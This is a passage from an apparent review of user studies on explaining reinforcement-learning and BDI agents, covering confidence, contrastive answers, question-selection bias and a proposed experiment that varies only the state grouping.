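Students' initial confidence was also a poor guide to what they knew. In Gridworld, 31 students began at the highest confidence level, but only 55 percent of them correctly said how many steps the agent would need, a number they could have read off the graph. All nine students who began at level 1 got it right. Liu and colleagues suspect that the confident students relied on their own idea of the task. Students whose confidence rose during the study did better on this question than the others (80 percent were right in Gridworld and 95 percent in Mountain Car), so some of the gains in confidence may reflect real learning.

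Tambwekar and Gombolay found a clearer conflict between what people like and what helps them. Participants rated the simplified text as significantly more useful than the diagram, although the diagram helped them predict more of the car's actions. The format had no significant effect on trust.

People may not generally prefer words to pictures. In *Why?* (2021), a study of a visual explanation tool, all ten participants preferred the tool's pictures to text, and several complained that the text took too much effort.

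Attitudes can also change for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Before answering questions, some of Tambwekar and Gombolay's participants watched the car reach a finish line, while others watched it crash. The same policy drove the car in both videos. Those who saw the crash had a worse attitude towards the agent but used the explanation just as well.

The study's main score also mixes knowledge with confidence. A right answer adds the participant's confidence, from 0.2 to 1, and a wrong answer subtracts it. The score is the total with the explanation minus the total without it. If someone gives the same right answer both times but goes from slightly confident (0.4) to extremely confident (1), their score rises by 0.6, although they have predicted nothing new. The result for the diagram doesn't depend on this, because people who had the diagram also gave more right answers.

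*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) tested whether shorter explanations help users, using belief-desire-intention agents, whose programs contain explicit goals and plans. Such an agent can list the goals, facts and preferences behind an action. In one example, an agent takes its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. A full answer to "Why did you do that?" has six parts, including that a colleague is out of her office and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop.

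A contrastive answer leaves out whatever doesn't distinguish the action from the foil. If the user asks why the agent took its own card instead of a colleague's, only two parts remain, that the agent had its own card and that it preferred to use it. Winikoff generated 1,000 random sets of goals and plans and compared full answers with contrastive ones. Once the full answers had more than ten parts, the median length of the contrastive answers stayed about the same as the full answers grew.

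The human study covered six actions by a pancake-making robot and a rescue drone. Participants received full answers, contrastive answers or no explanation. Winikoff analysed 104 of 161 responses after excluding people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent ratings of trust.

| | Contrastive against full answers | Either kind against no explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust | higher for both machines | no significant difference |
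| Belief that the machine acted correctly | higher in 2 of 6 scenarios | lower with full answers in 2 of 6 |
| Self-rated understanding | higher in 1 of 6 scenarios | not compared |
| Rated quality and level of detail | no significant difference | not compared |

On a five-point scale, median trust was about half a point higher with contrastive answers than with full ones, and the median without any explanation lay between the two. The result for understanding is weak, because six independent tests would produce at least one such difference by chance about a quarter of the time. Participants also did not have to demonstrate that they understood the machines.

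The wording of the drone's full answers may also have reduced trust. In two of the three drone scenarios, the task was to deliver supplies, but the full answers printed in the paper's supplement say it was to guide someone. The contrastive answers leave out the part with this error.

When Winikoff showed participants both versions, they preferred the contrastive answer in two scenarios and the full answer in two others, with no clear preference in the rest. In one scenario where they preferred the full answer, the drone had a low battery and flew towards a charging station. Its contrastive answer was that it did this "instead of charging the battery because I was not at the charging station". That is true, but it leaves out the low battery, which most people would want to know about. The answer had the right amount of detail for its foil, charging the battery, but few users would have had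 that foil in mind.

Winikoff suggests extending the method to other kinds of agents by using policy graphs to attribute beliefs and intentions to those agents. The graph's predicates would then limit which foils a user could ask about.

### How the test favours a grouping

The traffic-light agent, which goes up on the rare green lights, shows how much can depend on the choice of questions. Suppose readers see a graph with only the predicate *green* or only *red*, and always predict the most frequent action in it. They would be right this often:

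| How the researcher picks the questions | Graph with *green* | Graph with *red* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| in proportion to how often each colour occurs | 70% | 65% |
| each colour equally often | 78% | 44% |

With forty people per graph and one question each, as in the first CAPS study, a researcher would probably miss the difference in the first row but find the one in the second. Liu and colleagues picked their three pictures by hand, and Tambwekar and Gombolay chose clips that showed different kinds of behaviour. Both choices are reasonable, but they overrepresent situations that are rare in the agent's everyday operation.

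Groupings score well on prediction tests when each of their states has one usual action. These tests can miss differences that matter for other purposes. For example, the hospital robot's three groupings would score equally well on a prediction quiz based on random arrivals, although only the auditor's grouping shows the danger to wheelchair users.

On questions about goals, users instead do better with groupings that keep the states where the agent fulfils a desire separate from the others. If Luss and colleagues had asked for Pacman's next move, VIPER might have done better than SSX.

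Ratings are harder to interpret because explanation length also affects them, and not always in the same direction. Gyevnar and colleagues found that longer explanations got higher quality scores, while Winikoff found that the longer answers were trusted less. A finer grouping usually takes more words to describe, so length alone could raise or lower its rating, regardless of which states it merges.

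### An experiment that varies only the grouping

A direct test would use the same agent and recording throughout and change only the predicates. For the hospital robot, researchers could build separate graphs for the nurse, the auditor and the developer, then write out each graph in the same number of sentences, all of the form "When …, the robot waits in … of … cases."

Two more groups would serve as controls. One would see a graph based on predicates that don't affect what the robot does, such as the day of the week and the colour of the floor, so its sentences would be true but useless. The other would see no graph.

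Before the main tasks, everyone with a graph would match pictures of doorways to its sentences. This would show whether people can apply the predicates, which the first CAPS study measured by asking for the right node. Participants would then do all four tasks, whichever graph they had seen:

| Task | Graph that should help most |
| --- | --- |
| predict whether the robot will go or wait at a pictured doorway | any of the three |
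| say whether the robot is trying to deliver medicine | the nurse's |
| say whether anyone is at greater risk, and when | the auditor's |
| choose the repair that would save the most time | the developer's |

Each question would include the option "the explanation doesn't tell me", which would be the right answer for participants whose graph lacks the necessary fact. Participants would also rate their confidence in each answer. If the useless graph raised confidence as much as the others did, higher confidence would not be evidence of understanding.

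The predicates themselves could give away an answer. Someone who reads about wheelchairs may guess that wheelchair users are at risk, regardless of the numbers. Half of the participants should therefore see graphs of a repaired robot that waits for everyone. Wheelchairs would still appear in the auditor's graph, but the right answer would be that nobody is at greater risk.

The researchers would need about 93 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 70 percent correct answers on a single question, at the usual 5 percent significance level. Five groups would require 465 people, or twice as many if the researchers want to analyse the faulty and repaired robots separately.

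If the best grouping of states depends on purpose, each of the three graphs should do best on the task it was built for. If one graph did best on every task, designers could give it to everyone instead of tailoring the predicates to each user.
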